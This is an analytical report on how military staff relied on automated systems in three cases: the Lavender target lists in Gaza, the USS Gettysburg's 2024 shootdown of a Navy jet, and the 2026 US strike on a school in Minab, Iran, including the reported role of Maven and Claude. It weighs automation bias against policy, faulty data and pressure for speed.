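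The officer also received the estimate of civilian deaths without the evidence behind it. According to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), a man presented as an Israeli soldier described a map on which personnel could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. The army reportedly made such estimates by dividing Gaza into 620 sectors, comparing phone use in each with pre-war levels, and assuming that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held ten people would be counted as holding five, even if two displaced families had moved in. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four of the army's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

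### What 10% means for 1,000 names

If 10% of the names are wrong, a list of 1,000 contains about 900 militants and 100 other people. Checking that each target is male removes only the women among those 100. If 20 are women, 80 wrongly listed men remain among 980 names, or about 8%. At 20 seconds a name, checking the whole list takes about five and a half hours. At half an hour a name, it would take 500 hours, which helps explain why commanders wanted a faster method.

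The true error rate may have been higher than 10%, depending on what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham's report describes the sample in one place as testing affiliation with Hamas and in another as testing membership of its military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might pass the first test but would fail the second. This ambiguity matters more than sampling error, since a random sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about 3.4 percentage points.

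B. said officers also lowered the score required for an attack on days when targets ran out. Suppose the list starts with 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and the lower threshold adds 500 more, of which only 60% are right. The longer list then has 300 wrong names out of 1,500, an error rate of 20%, even though the software has not changed. The original sample would be a poor guide to the longer list's accuracy.

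Wrong names also account for only part of the civilian deaths. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed 1,000 such houses and 100 of the names were wrong, the strikes on wrong names would kill 1,100 civilians (the 100 men and the 1,000 people living with them), and the other strikes would kill 9,000. In this example, perfect identification would prevent only about 11% of the civilian deaths.

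### The military's account

The Guardian also reported the claims. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the newspaper that the military does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. The IDF called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and every target requires an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

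The denial that any such system exists is hard to believe, because the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described one in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In footage that Abraham obtained, the speaker said the system found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranked them, and that it had already helped in the fighting of May 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Because he gave the lecture before the war, it cannot show how officers used the system during the war.

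In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts. They can be reconciled on the review of names, because the IDF describe what their directives require while the officers describe what they did. A unit could have been required in writing to verify every target and still have accepted a voice check as verification. The accounts directly conflict on civilian deaths, because a fixed allowance for every junior suspect is not an individual assessment.

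### What later evidence adds

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, strongly supports the officers' account of the civilian limit. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. According to The Forward, the army acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that it had kept to the law.

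There is less new evidence about how officers reviewed names. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe their documentary of the same name, for which they interviewed 24 soldiers. Some of this testimony had already appeared in Abraham's earlier reports, so the 24 may include some of the original six. According to Ynet, the military replied that nobody could verify the interviewees' identities or roles, and that people rather than AI systems select targets and approve strikes. B. would agree that a person approved each strike, but he complained that the person added nothing.

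Academic work mostly relies on the same reporting. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) takes the 10% figure from earlier publications, and *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a UN Special Rapporteur's June 2025 statement that the military developed Lavender and the Gospel to generate target lists. Neither offers a new measurement of the error rate, so treating them as confirmation counts one sample several times. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the army's systems.

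### Biased reviewers, minimal review or tolerated deaths

If automation bias explains the approvals, officers could have looked for contrary evidence but accepted the score instead. Some of the testimony fits this explanation. B. recalled that officers checked Lavender's results at first and stopped once it seemed right most of the time, which is how complacency usually develops. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That preference may have been reasonable, depending on how well each would have performed.

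A policy of minimal review explains more of the testimony than automation bias does. If the army told officers to treat the classification as an order, those who did so were obeying, and even an officer who doubted the software would have approved the same names. One source defended the policy by saying that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant. On that reasoning, the depth of the check depended on the target's rank rather than on trust in the software. The commanders also knew that Lavender had an error rate and accepted it. They may still have relied on it too much if they kept trusting the 90% figure after the threshold fell.

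Tolerance of civilian deaths is a separate explanation, because strikes would have killed civilians even if every name had been right. B. said that when the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, attacks became "really difficult" because whole families were at home, and that the army then raised the limit again. Nothing in his account suggests that Lavender changed in between, so the limit seems to have had a large effect of its own. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that calculating civilian harm is not evidence of targeting civilians, and that the military makes the calculation to limit the harm. This is a fair point about the calculation, but allowing 20 deaths for one junior suspect is still a decision about how many civilian deaths to accept.

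Abraham and Szor make the stronger claim that the killing was intentional, which the IDF rejects. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI supplied the means. He cites a press account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. This is good evidence of pressure to produce targets, which would explain cursory reviews even if the reviewers did not place too much trust in the software. It is weaker evidence of what the officers who approved individual strikes intended.

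### Evidence that would tell them apart

The written orders from October 2023 would show how much review the army required. Computer logs would show whether officers could open the intelligence behind a score, and how often they did. If officers had the time and permission to check that intelligence but approved names it contradicted, automation bias would be a good explanation. If they had no access, or their superiors discouraged them from using it, the policy would explain the approvals better.

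Investigators could also compare how long officers spent checking Lavender's names with how long they spent on junior suspects proposed by human analysts. If officers approved the analysts' suspects after 20 seconds too, the software was not the reason for the brief check. Investigators could also look at whether officers rejected more names when a lower threshold made the list less accurate, as they should have if they were weighing the evidence.

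To assess the army's tolerance of civilian deaths, investigators would need to know how many it predicted for each strike, how many it allowed at the time and how many occurred. Just Security reports that the army rarely tried to count civilian deaths, even when it reviewed a strike. It also cites media reports that American and Israeli colleagues repeatedly warned senior officers that the method of estimating civilian presence was inaccurate. The army could argue that a rough estimate was better than none in the first weeks, but this defence weakens the longer officers kept using the method after the warnings, particularly as Israel had drones over Gaza that could have watched a house before a strike.

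## The USS Gettysburg friendly-fire incident, 2024

Unlike the officers in Gaza, who could approve targets without opening the intelligence behind a score, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg lacked information that they thought they were receiving. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the ship fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed. All four aviators survived.

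The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025, with names, punishments and many conclusions blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation most fully, and Air Force Times (2025) gives the most detailed timings.

### Two missiles in about a minute

The carrier and its escorts, known together as a strike group, had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to defend shipping against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence. On 21 December the group carried out its first strike on Houthi positions. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group's ships and aircraft then spent several hours fending off anti-ship cruise missiles and drones.

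| Time (UTC, 21 December) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The group launches its strike |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network joining ships and aircraft, is down |
| Evening | The Houthis respond earlier than expected, and commanders switch more jets to air defence |
| Before 23:25 | The jets head back while Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at one jet, then at another |
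| About 23:30 | The officer supervising the battle for the strike group has still not ordered a ceasefire |

The change of plan surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. Later, as aircraft landed on the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser concluded that every friendly aircraft was back. Anyone who believed this had little reason to suspect that a new contact was a late arrival. The ship's screens showed the two jets as "unknown", and the team in the combat information centre, where the crew directs combat, mistook them for cruise missiles.

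The first jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the second. Its crew saw the missile launch and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone, until it changed course towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it missed by about 100 feet (30 metres), according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

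### How the jets became "unknown"

On the day of the shootdown, Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear how the cruiser could have made the mistake, since radar and radio links connect the ships of a battle group. The investigation later found that several of those links had been failing for weeks.

The most direct way to recognise the jets was Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF. Gettysburg's IFF sometimes displayed out-of-date replies, failed to display Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). CEC combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one shared track.

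Link 16 offered another way to identify friendly aircraft, because each aircraft on the network regularly transmits its own position and identity. The investigators found that Link 16 on Gettysburg was "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the shootdown, and that these position messages also had a problem. The evening's three-hour outage cannot by itself explain the misidentification, because it ended more than two hours before the first shot. According to Business Insider, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment, which affected identification, mutual tracking and other functions.

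Radar coverage was also poor around the time of the engagement. A cruiser shuts down part of its main radar when a helicopter lands, to avoid harming the helicopter, and Gettysburg restored full coverage only shortly before it fired. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft watching the area from above, also had radar trouble. Such gaps affect identification as well as detection, because a ship that loses radar contact with an aircraft and then regains it may start a new track without the aircraft's earlier identification.

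### A fault the watch did not know about

Many of the crew knew that the IFF often failed, but those on duty during the shootdown did not know that it was failing then. The Washington Times (2025) attributes this to the change of watch. The crew had also not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

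A degraded link is an especially deceptive cause of missing data because operators can mistake its effect on the screen for a fact about the aircraft. A contact may appear as "unknown" because it did not reply, or because it replied and the ship failed to display the answer.

Whether a ship's IFF is working can greatly change what a missing reply implies. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and a ship with working IFF misses the reply from one jet in 20. A missile never replies, so a missing reply raises the probability of a missile from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. If the ship's IFF is down, it won't show a reply from any jet either, so the probability stays at 50%.

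A captain might reasonably fire even if the probability of a missile were 50%, since a missile could kill many more people than the two in the jet. But an officer who knew the probability was 50% would have a strong reason to use any remaining seconds for another check, such as asking the carrier whether it still had aircraft on approach, while an officer who believed it was 95% would see that check as a dangerous delay.

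### A common fault in the software

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in early 2025 in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote months before the Navy published its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so his details warrant more caution than the investigation's.

According to Eyer, at least one operator on Gettysburg had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. When the radar picked the jet up again, someone labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming hostile missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer also says that CEC was down and that the ship had not reported the outage.

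He traces much of this to Command and Decision, the part of Aegis that handles identification. He says its software tended to delay Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and electronic warfare reports such as the one about the jet's radar. The Navy had delivered the program without telling the ship about these faults.

If so, the signs of a friendly aircraft were dependent inputs and could all be missing for the same reason. At the one-in-20 figure for each, three independent channels would all miss the same jet only once in 8,000 times, so three missing signals would be almost conclusive evidence of a missile. But if a single fault blocks all three channels one time in 20, the probability of a missile is still only about 95%, and the second and third missing signals add no evidence to the first.

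Eyer also says that Aegis automatically queries a target before launch and will not fire at one that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. This guards well against a hasty crew, but a fault that blocks replies would disable the safeguard without a visible change at the console. The crew could then take the system's readiness to fire as one more sign that the target was hostile.

Published evidence supports part of this account. The investigators recorded problems with both Mode 5 and the Link 16 position messages. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. The equipment was not old; TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes Gettysburg as the most advanced working cruiser of its class after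 a long modernisation. The claims about the two operators who recognised the jet have less support, although they would fit the investigators' finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

### What the rest of the strike group knew

The two aircraft were coming in to land on the carrier. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what the group had taken for a cruise missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Eyer reports that at least one person on the carrier had identified the jet as friendly on the air defence circuit, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act.

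It is uncertain how long the staff's display had shown the correct identity. If the track had been blue for several minutes, the group had time to warn the cruiser, but if it turned blue only as the missile launched, even an alert observer could hardly have saved the first jet.

The strike group's admiral could veto the shots. Under what Eyer calls "command by negation", subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior stops them. The battle watch captain, who supervised the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

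That standard is demanding because the two launches were only about a minute apart. In that time, someone on the carrier would have had to recognize the mistake, reach the cruiser and be believed. Five minutes of silence is much harder to defend, particularly as the cruiser had targeted another friendly aircraft.

The best opportunity to share information came earlier in the day. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike, and the air defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. Members of the cruiser's watch did not understand "the departure and return to force plan", meaning when and how the jets would come back. A crew that knows this plan has evidence independent of IFF and data links, and can question a display showing two cruise missiles where two jets are due.

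The ships also had little experience working together. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. One strike group official told the investigators that the group never had the chance to try something, find that it did not work and try something else.

### Whom and what the investigators blamed

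The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up, and persisting, when a superior seems to be making a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only that page would think the equipment had worked.

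The full investigation discusses the equipment but puts most of the blame on people. It found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Investigators judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

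The investigators therefore cited trust in the system, missing data and poor use of available data, and gave the most weight to the last. That ranking is plausible for the strike group as a whole, which could have identified the jets if its members had talked to each other. It is less certain for the operators who had just come on watch, because they did not know that the IFF was faulty and their screens showed two unknown contacts after hours of real attacks.

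The case against Hodges is stronger, because a captain is responsible for knowing the condition of the ship's equipment. Investigators concluded that he could have understood and mitigated both the faulty systems and his crew's lack of proficiency. A careful captain who knew about weeks of IFF failures would have given a missing reply little weight. Whether such a captain would have held fire depends on what else the consoles showed. A jet coming in to land is usually much slower than an anti-ship cruise missile, so the speed readout could have been decisive. However, The Washington Times quotes the phrase "multiple data points" without listing them.

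Automation bias played a limited role in this incident. The Gettysburg team saw "unknown" and judged the aircraft hostile themselves, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 saw a missile symbol. The team's mistake was closer to an omission error, since they missed friendly aircraft that the system had failed to identify. Complacency is unlikely, because the IFF had been failing for weeks. A simpler explanation is that one watch did not tell the next about the faults. Fatigue may also have contributed, according to Business Insider.

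The investigation was broader than Eyer had predicted. He had expected the Navy to blame one captain and leave the wider problems alone. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who endorsed the investigation, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. Hodges left his command in January 2025, and the Navy has not said publicly what action it took against anyone.

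### The F-15E losses over Kuwait

Much less is known about the three American F-15Es lost to Kuwaiti air defences in March 2026. CENTCOM said the jets were supporting operations against Iran and that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM gave no cause in its statement and said the incident was under investigation, so there is no official basis for attributing the losses to IFF, data links or the operators' trust in a display.

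## The strike on the school in Minab, 2026

An American strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran and the day before Kuwaiti air defences shot down the three F-15Es. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American target records still listed it as military.

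Unlike a radar track, the building was stationary, and nobody had to decide within a minute whether to strike it. Satellite images and ordinary web pages showed that it was a school. It is unclear why the people who approved the strike either did not receive this easily found information or went ahead despite it.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Satellite images, videos and lists of victims establish what happened at the school. Almost everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

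### A school on a former base

The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers nearby disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field and other play areas appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried a Washington Post analysis, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and reports that a play area is visible on Google Earth from as early as 2017. In images from December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of children are playing in the yard.

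The weapon was probably a Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States is the only country in the conflict that uses Tomahawks, and a video that the Times verified shows one hitting the base beside the school that day. Officials told the newspaper anonymously that the military's preliminary investigation also identified a Tomahawk and found the United States responsible. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, concludes that at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. A teacher who survived said the first landed at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. The school had just begun sending children home because of the war, and many parents had half an hour's notice or less.

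According to the people who briefed the Times, officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated data. If so, the missile hit the coordinates they had set, and a more accurate weapon would also have hit the school.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is the closest the military has come to an admission.

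### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 |

The last two figures are the most reliable. Airwars identified all 157 people by name from many separate sources. The prosecutor is an Iranian official, but he lowered his country's count after DNA tests, and a UN mission also arrived at 157. Early counts were difficult because, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman, rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies.

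KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March, gives a death toll of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. But the prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total for children and adults together, so 182 may count some of the adults twice. His list includes 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents and a six-month-old fetus. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, although many reports call the building a girls' school.

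### How the military label survived

The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The DIA keeps the official record of possible targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. When the DIA passed its data to Central Command, the "target coding" labelled the school building as a military target, according to the Times's anonymous sources. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information elsewhere.

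The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database. Another analyst using the tool could have read the note, but an officer at Central Command who opened the target record would have seen only the old classification, with no sign that the note existed. It is unclear whether the analyst who wrote the note knew that it would not reach the database.

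At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Staff also reviewed the building several times over the years, but no one updated its entry, so the wrong label remained. Each review may have made the entry look better supported than it was.

The age of the satellite images does not fully explain why the school was mistaken for part of a base. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence, the entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years. If the reported age is right, even the old images showed a building that no longer looked like part of a base. Perhaps reviewers checked only that the building was still standing, or relied on the written classification without studying the images.

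The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated database called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A finished MARS might have helped if it had drawn on the tool containing the analyst's note, but much less if nobody had time to act on what it contained. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Trump then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, so commanders depended on records the agency had little reason to keep current before then.

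This kind of mistake is older than AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin".

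### The warnings in the database

In July, CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that senior commanders had approved strike lists despite knowing that their records were old. The sources said that the database used to develop targets displayed automatic warnings that the intelligence on certain sites was years out of date and needed rechecking, and that a target could join a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two of them said that the commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) gives a full summary.

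Central Command's analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and could not finish. They started with those they considered most important, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which move and could have killed American troops within hours. They left fixed sites for later, and the record for the base beside the school was still more than ten years old when the war began. According to Xinhua's summary of the same CNN report, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for more targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards.

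The analysts' order of work was sensible, but it does not justify striking sites they had not reached. A naval building could not move, and the United States had chosen the day the war began. Commanders could argue that a surprise attack catches people and equipment at a base before they disperse. That is a reason to strike the base early, but not to strike every building in the old compound without checking a recent photograph.

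The reports do not establish how many of the records carried a warning. If most did, the warnings showed that the list as a whole was unreliable, but not which target was a school. People also tend to stop reading a message that appears on nearly every record. The commanders could not see the analyst's note, but if CNN's sources are right, they could still see that nobody had checked the entry for years, unlike the officer who saw only the old classification.

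### The reviews before the strike

When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite photographs. Central Command is also responsible for checking what it receives. Officials told the Times that these checks sometimes do not happen in the opening days of a war, and that they did not yet know who had failed to verify the school.

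American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that no commander would think of skipping it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not known whether that review included vetting.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual practice from interviews with former military officials. The compound would have been on a target list that Central Command had built over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. People would have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something looked odd, they could request a computer-vision check, in which software compares images of a site pixel by pixel to find changes.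 Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested one.

In that arrangement, the software was the best tool for finding the changes, but it looked for them only after a person became suspicious. Reviewers with old information had little reason to become suspicious, as Albergotti points out, unless they compared recent images with earlier ones themselves.

### Why more approvals added little

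Before the strike, the target had apparently passed through the DIA, Central Command's planners, its lawyers and a senior officer. If all four started from the same database entry, they were not independent checks. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility can correctly decide whether attacking a naval facility is lawful without learning that the building is a school.

The chain of approval may even have made the error harder to find, because a planner could assume that the DIA had confirmed the classification, and a commander could assume that the planner had. Senator Tim Kaine used the phrase "verified targets" in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). A reader would naturally take this to mean that someone had recently looked at the site.

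Adding another approver working from the same record would not have changed much, however careful that person was, and even if they had an afternoon rather than the 20 seconds spent on some of the scored names in Gaza. A recent satellite image or an internet search would have been enough to expose the mistake. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

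This makes Minab different from most of the air-defence cases. The operator who shot down Flight 752 may have had no way to reach the centre that had cleared the airliner, whereas Central Command had days or weeks and some of the best imagery in the world. The relevant data was hard to see from the target record alone, but it could have been very clear to anyone who looked beyond it.

### What Maven and Claude do

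The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main decision-support system for targeting. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program, where personnel can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti writes that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets and help personnel rank them, choose weapons and work out how much fuel the mission needs.

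Claude, Anthropic's language model, was one of the models connected to Maven. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. The Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of broader uses, including "target identification" and simulating battles. Hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but the military had built it too deeply into its systems to remove it quickly.

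Maven almost certainly mattered to the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The first figure counts targets struck and the second counts targets suggested, but they are so close that one may be a distorted version of the other.

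None of this establishes what Maven did with the school. It could have proposed the site after analysing data, displayed an entry already on Central Command's list, or only helped to assign a missile to the site. In the last two cases, the software would have passed on a human error without assessing the site itself. A language model's summary could also have left out the date of the record, making it harder to see how old the data was, but no published report shows that this happened.

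Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final call at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both are probably right about the human role, since even the reports most critical of the military describe a senior officer's approval.

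### Old data, bypassed warnings or reliance on AI

The first detailed accounts, in March, played down the role of AI. Officials told the Times that investigators had examined AI models and other software and that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. They called it a common human error in wartime. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can process far more information than human analysts and would have been better at noticing small changes in the images. GZERO Media also warned that people were blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it in the strike.

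In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that the investigators had found a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

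These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The March reports mainly explain where the false information came from, and Bloomberg agrees with them on that. CNN and Bloomberg address why nobody stopped it. A person could have failed to update the record, Maven could have turned that record into a recommendation, and a commander under pressure could have approved it despite a warning.

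The main disagreement is about how much difference Maven's recommendation made. If the site had been on Central Command's list for decades, the recommendation probably repeated the old label. An officer who saw both might have thought that new analysis had confirmed the label. In that case the software would have contributed to the error without making a separate mistake. But the Guard's navy was a priority on the first day, and planners working by hand from the same list might well have chosen the same building.

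A stronger argument against the software is that with slower tools, the military might have struck fewer sites on the first day, and analysts could have updated a larger share of the records. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. His claim is plausible, but an average review time based on 1,000 strikes in a day would exaggerate the pressure, because staff could review fixed targets long before the war. It was also commanders who decided how many targets to strike before the records were ready.

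Palantir's denial is believable in a narrow sense, since former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers had programmed them to do. The Navy's investigator came to a similar conclusion about Aegis in 1988, although the ship's large screens did not show altitude. Nobody outside the investigation knows how Maven displayed the classification's age and the warning. If it presented a ten-year-old classification the same way as one from last week, the design was poor even if the program ran correctly. The case against the software is much weaker if it showed the age and the warning prominently.

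Calling the strike a case of automation bias would be premature. Bloomberg's account fits a commission error. In CNN's account, the automated warnings were right and people overrode them, which is closer to the reverse. Both accounts could be true if the officers trusted the output that let them work faster and dismissed the warnings that would have slowed them down. But then their preference for speed would explain the strike better than their trust in machines would, and they might also have ignored a junior analyst who told them the list was out of date.

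The sources' accounts may also depend on where they work. The DIA kept the old record, Central Command approved the strike, and the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir both have a stake in the software's reputation. An official from any of them could describe the facts honestly and still emphasise someone else's part. The news reports generally omit where their sources work, so readers cannot correct for this. The computer logs would be better evidence, because they should show when Maven first listed the building, what the approving officer's screen contained and whether anyone opened the record behind it.

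### The unpublished investigation

An anonymous US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. According to an anonymous official quoted by Michigan Public (2026), the military had opened a formal investigation by 12 March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

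By then, lawmakers say, the investigating officer had already given Central Command a first version of the report. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that the military had never begun a standard review. After a strike, the military assesses the damage in up to three stages. The first two, which establish what the weapon hit, were complete within a week. In the third, DIA analysts study all available imagery and intelligence to determine more fully what happened. Three anonymous sources told Cohen that leaders had not ordered this stage and that only a few officers could see what the investigators had learned.

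A US official told Cohen that the military had wanted an independent inquiry by people who had no part in the strike, and that this replaced the third stage. The official said the report took longer because the failures went back years and involved several organisations. The need for independence is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging its own records, but it doesn't justify keeping the lessons from officers who were still choosing targets in Iran, possibly from the same database.

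In July, Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The findings were still secret more than three weeks after the elections on 3 November.

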